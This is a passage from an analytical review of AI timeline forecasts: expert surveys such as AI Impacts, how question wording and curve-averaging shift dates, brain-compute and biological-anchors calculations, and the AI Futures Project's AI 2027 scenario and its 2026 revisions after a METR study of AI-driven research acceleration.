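| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 | 50 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to technology reports | Machines equivalent to the brain | 2085 | 80 |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people, probably his acquaintances | AI surpasses human intelligence | 2030–2050 | 23–43 |
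| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 participants | AI passes the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37 people, half of them in AGI | AI as good as people at science and programming | 2035 | About 23 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | HLMI, weaker sense | 2040 | About 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI experts | Human-level AI | 2061 | 44 |
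| Walsh, 2017 | 548 newspaper readers | Human-level AI | 2039 | 22 |
| Gruetzemacher, 2018 | 164 people at AI conferences | Human-level AI | 2074 | 56 |
| Zhang and Dafoe, reported 2019 | US adults | HLMI, easier definition | 2026 | 7 |
| GovAI, 2019 | 296 AI researchers | Human-level AI | 2059 | 40 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
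| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts on its panel | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
| IST, 2026 | 111 national security practitioners | AGI | 2032 | 6 |

For the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the table shows the total number of participants. AI Impacts gave many questions to only some of them to keep the questionnaire short, so the HLMI dates come from 461 people in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023.

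The IST respondents stand out for their confidence as well as their early date, with only eight years between their best guess and the year by which they were 90% sure. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 but did not reach 90% until 2186. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because a combined curve includes the very late dates of the most sceptical researchers, while a median respondent's answer does not. Even so, if AGI has not arrived by 2041, most of the national security practitioners will have been seriously wrong, whereas the researchers' combined forecast of 2023 gave that outcome more than an even chance.

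## How wording and arithmetic change a survey's date

In 2023, AI Impacts asked each respondent for three numbers about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, rather than a single date. It fitted a curve to each respondent's numbers and averaged 1,714 of these curves to get 2047. Other researchers in the same survey answered a differently worded question about what looks like nearly the same event, and their combined date was 2116. Both dates depend on choices about wording and arithmetic that people rarely mention when they quote the dates.

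### Three numbers from each respondent

People who got the HLMI question first read a definition of HLMI and instructions to ignore adoption and assume that science would continue without major disruption. As Grace and colleagues explain, a randomly chosen half then estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. For most other milestones, the longest period was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

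Some answers were impossible. An event can't have a 60% chance of happening within ten years and a 30% chance within twenty, because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty. Grace and colleagues removed about 8% of the answers about milestones, mostly because they were incomplete or contained probabilities that fell over time. They kept the answer "never" and entered it as 100 million years.

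### Fitting a curve

Three answers leave gaps. Someone who gives 10% in five years and 50% in twenty has said nothing about year twelve. The two halves of the sample also answered different questions, so AI Impacts could not combine them directly. It therefore fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, which gives a probability for every year:

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

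F(t) is the chance that HLMI arrives within t years of the survey. The number θ stretches the curve over a longer or shorter period, k changes its shape, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. If the respondent gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, a computer looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

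A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, so the fitted curve often differs a little from the person's answers. It also eventually approaches 100%, even for someone who thinks HLMI may be impossible.

### Averaging the curves

AI Impacts then took the average of all the curves in each year. For N respondents, the combined curve is

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

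and the headline date is the year in which it reaches 50%. This is different from asking what date the typical respondent gave, as three invented respondents can show.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2 | 15 | 50 |
| David | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| Emma | 30 | 200 | 660 |

A gamma curve with k = 1 fits each of them almost exactly. Its formula is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years to a 50% chance.

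The median of the three medians is David's 20 years. But after 20 years Carla's curve is at 60%, David's at 50% and Emma's at 7%, so the average is 39%. After 30 years the curves are at 75%, 65% and 10%, and the average is 50%. If these three had answered in 2023, the median of their medians would be 2043, but the averaged curve would reach 50% in 2053.

Emma's answer causes the whole difference. If she had written "never", the averaged curve would reach 50% after about 35 years, and the median would still be David's 20. The averaged curve would also not rise above 67%, because a third of the respondents would add nothing to it. Recording "never" as 100 million years instead of a million would make almost no difference, and Grace and colleagues found the same with the real answers.

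Averaging the years themselves would be much worse. In the real survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences of its own, shows a milder version of the problem. On one question, 377 members of the public gave answers with a median of 2050 and a mean of 2118.

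### Asking for a year or for a probability

The table below gives the median answers before any curve fitting, from Adamczewski's reanalysis. FAOL stands for full automation of labor, the version of the question about occupations instead of tasks.

| What respondents filled in | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
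| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away. Those asked for a probability gave HLMI only a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The gap is similar after fitting and averaging, with 50% reached in 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. If AI Impacts had used only one form of the question, it would have announced either 2040 or 2057. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

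The same thing happens with more familiar milestones. The survey split its sample at random into two halves, which should have had much the same opinions. In the half asked for a probability, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the half asked for a year, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

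Either form of the question may influence the answer. People asked for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely have to assume that it will almost certainly arrive, and they may choose a number of years that is easy to imagine, while people asked for the chance within ten years can simply write 0%. Neither form is obviously better, so AI Impacts uses both and combines the answers.

The median answers are also nearly all round numbers. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers for FAOL were 50, 100 and 200 years. These look like rough impressions, as one would expect from a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes to complete.

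Wording can have a far larger effect when the probabilities are small. In a study cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe were nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts notes in the *FAQ* about its survey methods that this extreme result has appeared only once, and doubts that researchers used to probabilities would be so easily swayed.

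### Why jobs seem so much harder than tasks

The largest effect of wording on the dates is the 69-year gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is made up of tasks, or is one complicated task, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. If anything, FAOL should come slightly earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation. But in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the FAOL date was more than sixty years later than the HLMI date.

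Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions that might explain the gap. One is that they told only the HLMI group to assume no major disruption to science. The researchers' forecasts could therefore be consistent if they thought a war or some other catastrophe might delay automation. But the HLMI curve reached 50% in 2047, while Adamczewski's rerun of the FAOL curve reached only 20% in 2051. For disruption alone to reduce 50% to 20%, respondents would have to give at least a 60% chance to a disruption that prevented automation by 2051 (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). Probably few of them thought disruption was that likely.

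The questions that came just before also differed. The FAOL group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just done this is unlikely to give an early date for all occupations. The HLMI group did not have to think of the hardest task. If this explains the gap, many respondents had no settled forecast, and their dates depended on the examples they had just considered.

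People may also have misread the FAOL question as asking when machines will replace workers, although AI Impacts told them to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues read it this way in their review of AGI forecasting, describing the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents who made this mistake could still have a stable forecast, in which machines become able to do everything by mid-century and employers take many decades to use them. But HLMI machines are cheaper than workers by definition, so a delay of 69 years would need some explanation.

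Respondents may instead have read "task" as something narrow and well defined, such as folding laundry, and "occupation" as also including vague responsibilities and long-term judgment. In that case their answers are consistent, but 2047 is a date for something well short of human-level AI. The combined forecasts give this reading some support, because they put the full automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI, which makes no sense if "every task" includes everything that surgeons and AI researchers do.

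A related idea is that respondents thought of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work. Their answers about which occupation would be automated last count against this. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by scientists (77) and healthcare (56). If they had seen manual skill as the main obstacle, they would probably have named more builders and plumbers.

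Other answers also suggest that respondents did not take the definition of HLMI literally. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi points to their median estimate of a 10% chance that machines will be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. He argues that any machine able to beat people at every task would be vastly better from the start. His argument is too strong, since a machine could be only slightly better at everything. But AI Impacts told respondents that "vastly better" could also mean vastly cheaper, and a 10% chance of that seems low.

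The explanations involving narrow tasks and preceding questions are the most convincing, and they could both be true. Asking the same people about both HLMI and FAOL would be a direct test. AI Impacts asked each person about only one, so no respondent had to notice or defend the gap.

In all three surveys, asking for probabilities gave later dates, and so did asking about occupations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that also drew on researchers who had published at two of these conferences, and found no significant difference between the dates its new respondents gave and those from 2016. Researchers as a group therefore tend to give the same answer to the same question, but they may not have a date in mind before they read it.

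### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers with different curves and different ways of combining them. He found that the fitting method wrongly treats every error of five percentage points as equally serious, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much larger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to thousands to one. He judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

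He tried to correct this by replacing the sum of squares with the log loss, which penalises such errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily:

−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

He also tried several other families of curve, including a flexible one that passes exactly through all three answers. None of this changed the combined result much, because most of the original fits were acceptable and the errors in the rest had little effect on the average.

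The method of combining the curves matters more. Adamczewski prefers to take the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean. The median gives later dates than the mean for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. A small group who expect HLMI very soon can pull the mean up in the early years, and a small group who expect it very late can hold it down in the later years, but neither has much effect on the median. When HLMI and FAOL are kept apart, the 50% date is similar either way, so the choice changes the real headline dates less than it does in the example of Carla, David and Emma.

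Neither method is clearly right. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. He also considered a method based on odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The mean is 5.5%, and the odds method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean hardly changes, to 5.05%, but the odds method gives 1.0%. The odds method fails if anyone says 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

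His most important choice for the headline date is to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers, giving each wording equal weight.

| Question | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

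His rerun of the published method puts FAOL in 2110 instead of 2116, a small difference on this scale. Many respondents gave FAOL almost no chance even in the distant future, so the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Emma affected the average in the same way.

Pooling the questions is open to dispute, because if respondents were thinking of two different events, 2073 is a date for neither. Adamczewski defends it by arguing that people will remember only one number, and that without a combined figure they will choose the one they prefer. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date (2047) and one also gave the FAOL date (2116).

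The FAOL date also depends on extrapolation. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for periods of up to 50 years. The longest period ends in 2073, and the median answer for it was 10%. For these respondents, the curve between 2073 and 2116 is entirely extrapolated.

### How much respondents disagree

Respondents disagree far more than a single date shows. Of those who gave years for HLMI, the middle 70% put the date by which it is 50% likely between 2030 and 2073, or 7 to 50 years away. That 43-year range is more than three times the much-discussed drop in 2023. On the pooled question, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

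Respondents disagree even more sharply about FAOL. Adamczewski found that their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average curve passes 50% a few years later, but it largely combines people who think FAOL will almost certainly have arrived by then with people who think it almost certainly won't have, and few of them would call the chance even.

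Grace and colleagues' graphs show a narrow band around the average curve. The band is narrow because the survey had 1,714 answers, enough to measure the average quite precisely. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. Grace and colleagues explain this and plot a random selection of individual curves, but a casual reader could still easily mistake the narrow band for agreement among respondents.

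Some of the disagreement comes from the wording, because the pooled answers cover four versions of the question. But people who saw the same version also differed by decades.

### Who answers

AI Impacts emailed 20,066 researchers in 2023, and about 1,600 of the emails failed. Of the rest, 15% answered at least one question. That is below the median response rate of 26% in an analysis of 199 surveys that Grace and colleagues cite, but above the rate of about 10% that the analysis suggests for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts.

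A low response rate biases a survey's results if people with certain opinions are more likely to reply. Suppose that researchers who expect HLMI within 20 years are twice as likely to answer as everyone else. If half of the respondents expect it within 20 years, the share among all researchers is only a third. Readers can't tell from the response rate alone whether this has happened.

AI Impacts tried to prevent non-response bias in several ways. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a trial with about a thousand people in each group, those offered $50 were substantially more likely to respond than those offered nothing, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone. It also sent repeated reminders. In 2022 it had varied the logos on the invitation, in case researchers were reacting to organisations known for worrying about AI, and the response rates hardly differed.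 The *FAQ* says this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation varied too.

In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, up from 73% in 2022, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey but left without answering anything, having seen at most the first three pages.

AI Impacts also looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. Most of these characteristics had no significant connection with the answers about HLMI. But the comparisons by citations and by time in the field had only about fifty people in each group, so they could easily have missed a difference of several years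 in the forecasts.

The clearest exception is people who took their first degree in Asia. They responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question, so their share of all the researchers AI Impacts contacted was probably about 46%. Weighting their answers at 46% would make the HLMI date roughly a year earlier. Critics usually suspect the opposite bias, that the survey attracts people who expect powerful AI soon.

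Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of such machines gave a median 5% risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole sample. Grace and colleagues report 9% among those who had thought about these effects a lot. The *FAQ* reports this check only for the risk, so it doesn't show whether those who had thought little about the effects also gave the same dates as the whole sample.

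Nobody has measured the opinions of people who never reply. Looking up their jobs and citations is a poor substitute, because two researchers with identical careers can expect HLMI fifty years apart. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to explain why, and 12 did, out of tens of thousands. Two of them declined because they expected such research to have harmful effects, such as drawing attention away from present-day problems. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50, to see whether researchers who needed more persuading give different answers. That would be a good test. Until someone tries it, the results could be biased by several years in either direction, though the bias is probably smaller than the difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

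### What a survey median is good for

Medians from these surveys are most useful for comparing one year with another, because most of the wording effects should cancel out if the questions and the arithmetic stay the same. A trend is more credible when the medians for both versions of the question move in the same direction. The HLMI and FAOL medians both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, so either one supports the conclusion that researchers had come to expect powerful AI sooner. But the two moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, so it would be unwise to draw any conclusion about a trend over that period.

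The subtitle of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later surveys. If a new date comes from his method, it should be compared with the 2023 answers analyzed the same way, not with the published 2047.

The surveys can also correct false impressions of what researchers believe. In 2023, about one in seven of the published researchers who gave years for HLMI put the 50% date in 2030 or earlier. Such an early date was therefore a minority view but not a fringe one, and the field had not agreed on it.

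The median deserves much less trust as a forecast, even if researchers are good at forecasting. AI Impacts itself calls the answers rough estimates, though it considers them often better than the unstated guesses that policy would otherwise depend on. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points instead of one, saying that researchers thought it unlikely (20%) that all tasks or occupations could be automated by 2048, and likely (80%) by 2103. That summary still depends on pooling the two questions, so a careful writer would also say what the researchers were asked.

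## Dates computed from trends and models

Survey respondents mostly give rough impressions, and when an impression turns out wrong, nobody can tell which part was mistaken. Some forecasters instead calculate a date by finding a quantity that has grown steadily, estimating how much of it human-level AI would require, and working out when it will reach that amount. The result can be as wrong as a guess, but other people can check the numbers behind it and replace the bad ones.

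### Computing power and the brain

The oldest calculations compare computers with the human brain. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations per second to do the work of the retina, and about 10,000 times as many, or ten trillion (10¹³), to do the work of the whole brain. In 1988 he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010.

Kurzweil counted the connections between nerve cells. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection:

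10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He wrote that in 1997, $2,000 bought chips that could do about 2 × 10⁹ such calculations per second. Matching the brain would take ten million times as many, which is about 23 doublings. He expected one doubling a year, so a computer at that price would match the brain in 2020.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 2,000 times Moravec's, but at one doubling a year the difference delays the date by only 11 years. The date is more sensitive to the growth rate. If each doubling took 18 months instead of 12, the 23 doublings would last until about 2032.

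Both calculations give the date of a fast enough computer. Using them to date human-level AI requires assuming that the right software will exist by then or soon afterwards. Supercomputers as fast as Moravec required arrived when he predicted, but the software did not exist by then. Kurzweil allowed nine years for the software, since he expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, but his calculation does not produce that figure.

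By 1999 Moravec had moved his date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had each settled on the late 2020s by about 2000. The project thinks these predictions hold up surprisingly well compared with what most people would have predicted at the time. That is fair to Kurzweil and Legg, whose dates still look possible, but generous to Moravec, whose two dates are thirty years apart.

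### Biological anchors

The brain's speed suggests how much computation an AI needs to run, but training a modern AI system takes far more computation than running it for a day. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI about as capable as a person, and when someone could afford it. People call her report "biological anchors" because she tied her estimates to facts about living things. It was the best-known forecast of its kind in the early 2020s.

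Her calculation went roughly as follows:

1. She made several estimates of the computation that training would take. One used the total performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history. Others used the size and speed of the human brain, and assumed that the AI would have to practise tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. Longer tasks make training more expensive, because the AI has to do more work before it finds out whether it succeeded.
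2. She projected "effective compute". This is the amount of money companies spend on a training run, times the computation each dollar buys, times the efficiency of their algorithms.
3. She weighted her estimates by how plausible she found them. The chance of such an AI by a given year is the share of the weight that the available computation would cover by then.

The median came out at about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

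### The input that was wrong

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report using John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. Her large mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%.

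Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She thought progress towards human-level AI would be slower, because researchers cannot aim directly at a goal nobody has reached, so she used 30% a year, which is a halving about every 32 months. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program was an easy task. Even a halving every 16 months would have meant only 68% a year. Cotra had warned readers that of her four main inputs, this was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about".

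A simplified calculation shows how much the error mattered. Suppose effective compute had to grow a trillionfold from its 2020 level, the twelve orders of magnitude Alexander mentions. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, this takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth expected in the original model | 3.6 times | 21.6 | 2042 |
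| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 | 2033 |
| All growth rates corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 | 2032 |

The original model gives a later date than 2042 because Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive. But correcting only its assumption about algorithms removes most of the error.

Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the possibility that AI would help improve AI, which moved the median about ten years earlier, to 2043. With Crox's corrections, Davidson's version gives 2030. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, treats this as a partial success for the method, since 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect. This is weak confirmation because it compares one forecast with others. Alexander also helped write a well-known scenario with an even earlier date.

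*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can measure the mistake until human-level AI exists, but it may matter less than the reply suggests, because at the corrected growth rate an estimate a thousand times too high delays the predicted date by only about three years.

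Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a different objection at the time. He argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. A calculation based on a single route to AI gives too late a date if another route is quicker. So far, no new method has replaced the existing ones, because they improved faster than Cotra expected.

Some readers suspect that Cotra settled on a median of 2050 first and then chose inputs that produced it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had shaped the result, without any intent to deceive, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had only one recent study to work from and little room to choose. The commenter answered that she did have room, because her 2022 revision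 listed about five changes that shortened the forecast. Cotra had attributed that revision mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. A forecaster with the same facts could therefore have reached 2040 in 2020, though this doesn't prove the suspicion.

### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Newer forecasting models extrapolate trends in what AI can do instead of comparing AI with a brain. The AI Futures Project based its forecast on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that gives AI models software tasks to find their "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The project extended the trend in time horizons to the level at which it expects an Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would choose over all its human programmers.

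The difficulty is that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the project added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version assumes that the extra speed (the uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, estimated that programmers were twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast:

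5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of May 2028. The present uplift is uncertain, but large errors in it change the date only moderately. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. An uplift of 1.2 would delay the date to about May 2029, and 4 would bring it forward to September 2027.

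The full model also has a feedback loop. When AI writes code faster, a company can run more experiments, which improves the next AI. Coding is only part of research, so the model separately tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

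After SAR, new ideas keep getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but each improvement in AI also makes it better at finding them. If the AI's research taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, much as in Yudkowsky's example of computers that redesign themselves. Otherwise, progress slows until someone builds more computers. Some of the model's inputs come from data, but the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses, so its forecasters also adjust the model's dates by judgment.

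### AI 2027 and its later dates

The project became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. It described month by month how AI might automate coding, then research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. That year was the mode, the single most likely year, and the medians were later, but many readers took 2027 for a firm prediction.

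A forecast's most likely year and its median can differ considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the group kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year and partly because "it would be annoying to change".

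The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows the median dates that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have given over time for AGI, meaning AI that matches top experts.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
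| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | January 2035 |

Some early entries are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for instance, comes from the 30% chance he gave to machines matching people by 2040. His November 2020 date is for a "point of no return", not AGI itself.

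At the end of 2025, newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat from 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a new median, which overstated the change in Kokotajlo's view by a year, and some attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo. Still, the new model that the project released in December 2025 did put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the project decided to assume that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. New evidence about AI was a smaller factor.

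In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo divided actual progress on each measure by predicted progress, and found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, they had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%.

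A pace can be converted into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline in proportion. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, twenty months of the scenario take about 31 months, and the passage from automated coding to superintelligence falls between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected companies to add computers and staff more slowly in later years.

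The 65% depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction separately, instead of grouping similar ones, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July 2026, with more data, the preferred figure had risen to about 75%, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave a range of 70–90%. Part of the shortfall also arose because the forecasters revised their starting point. They now thought AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario.

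Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were also getting earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90% sure that an Automated Coder would exist by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. They used the same model, so the forty-year difference came from the guesses they put into it and the adjustments they made afterwards.

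In August, forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. The forecasters admit in the update that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards numbers that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

### The revisions of November 2026

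On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its AI. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The evidence is difficult to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Chan and Huamani (2026) report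 in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, or roughly 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). That put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. In December 2025 the project had moved its dates later because it expected AI to help researchers less at this stage, and METR's estimate suggests that this change was a mistake.

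All the forecasters now expected SAR in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development, and called for a pause. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance by the end of 2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They had used several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
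| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These dates agree well, but nearly all of them depend on what one company and its employees reported about the same few months. The last method also takes METR's estimate as correct, which is risky when the model had considered it so unlikely. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up this large, and that a study like METR's would find one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. After such a finding, the chance that the speed-up is real should be

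(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

A forecaster could justify a much higher figure by deciding that the 4% came from a bad model. Lifland and colleagues concluded that something in their model was wrong, but had not established what. If the model is wrong, the simulations that happened to match METR's estimate may also be wrong about the future.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the study, reached a similar view by simple arithmetic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the point that capability depends on both training computation and algorithms. If overall progress has doubled while training computation grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of progress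 is proportional to

√(researchers' work × computation for experiments)

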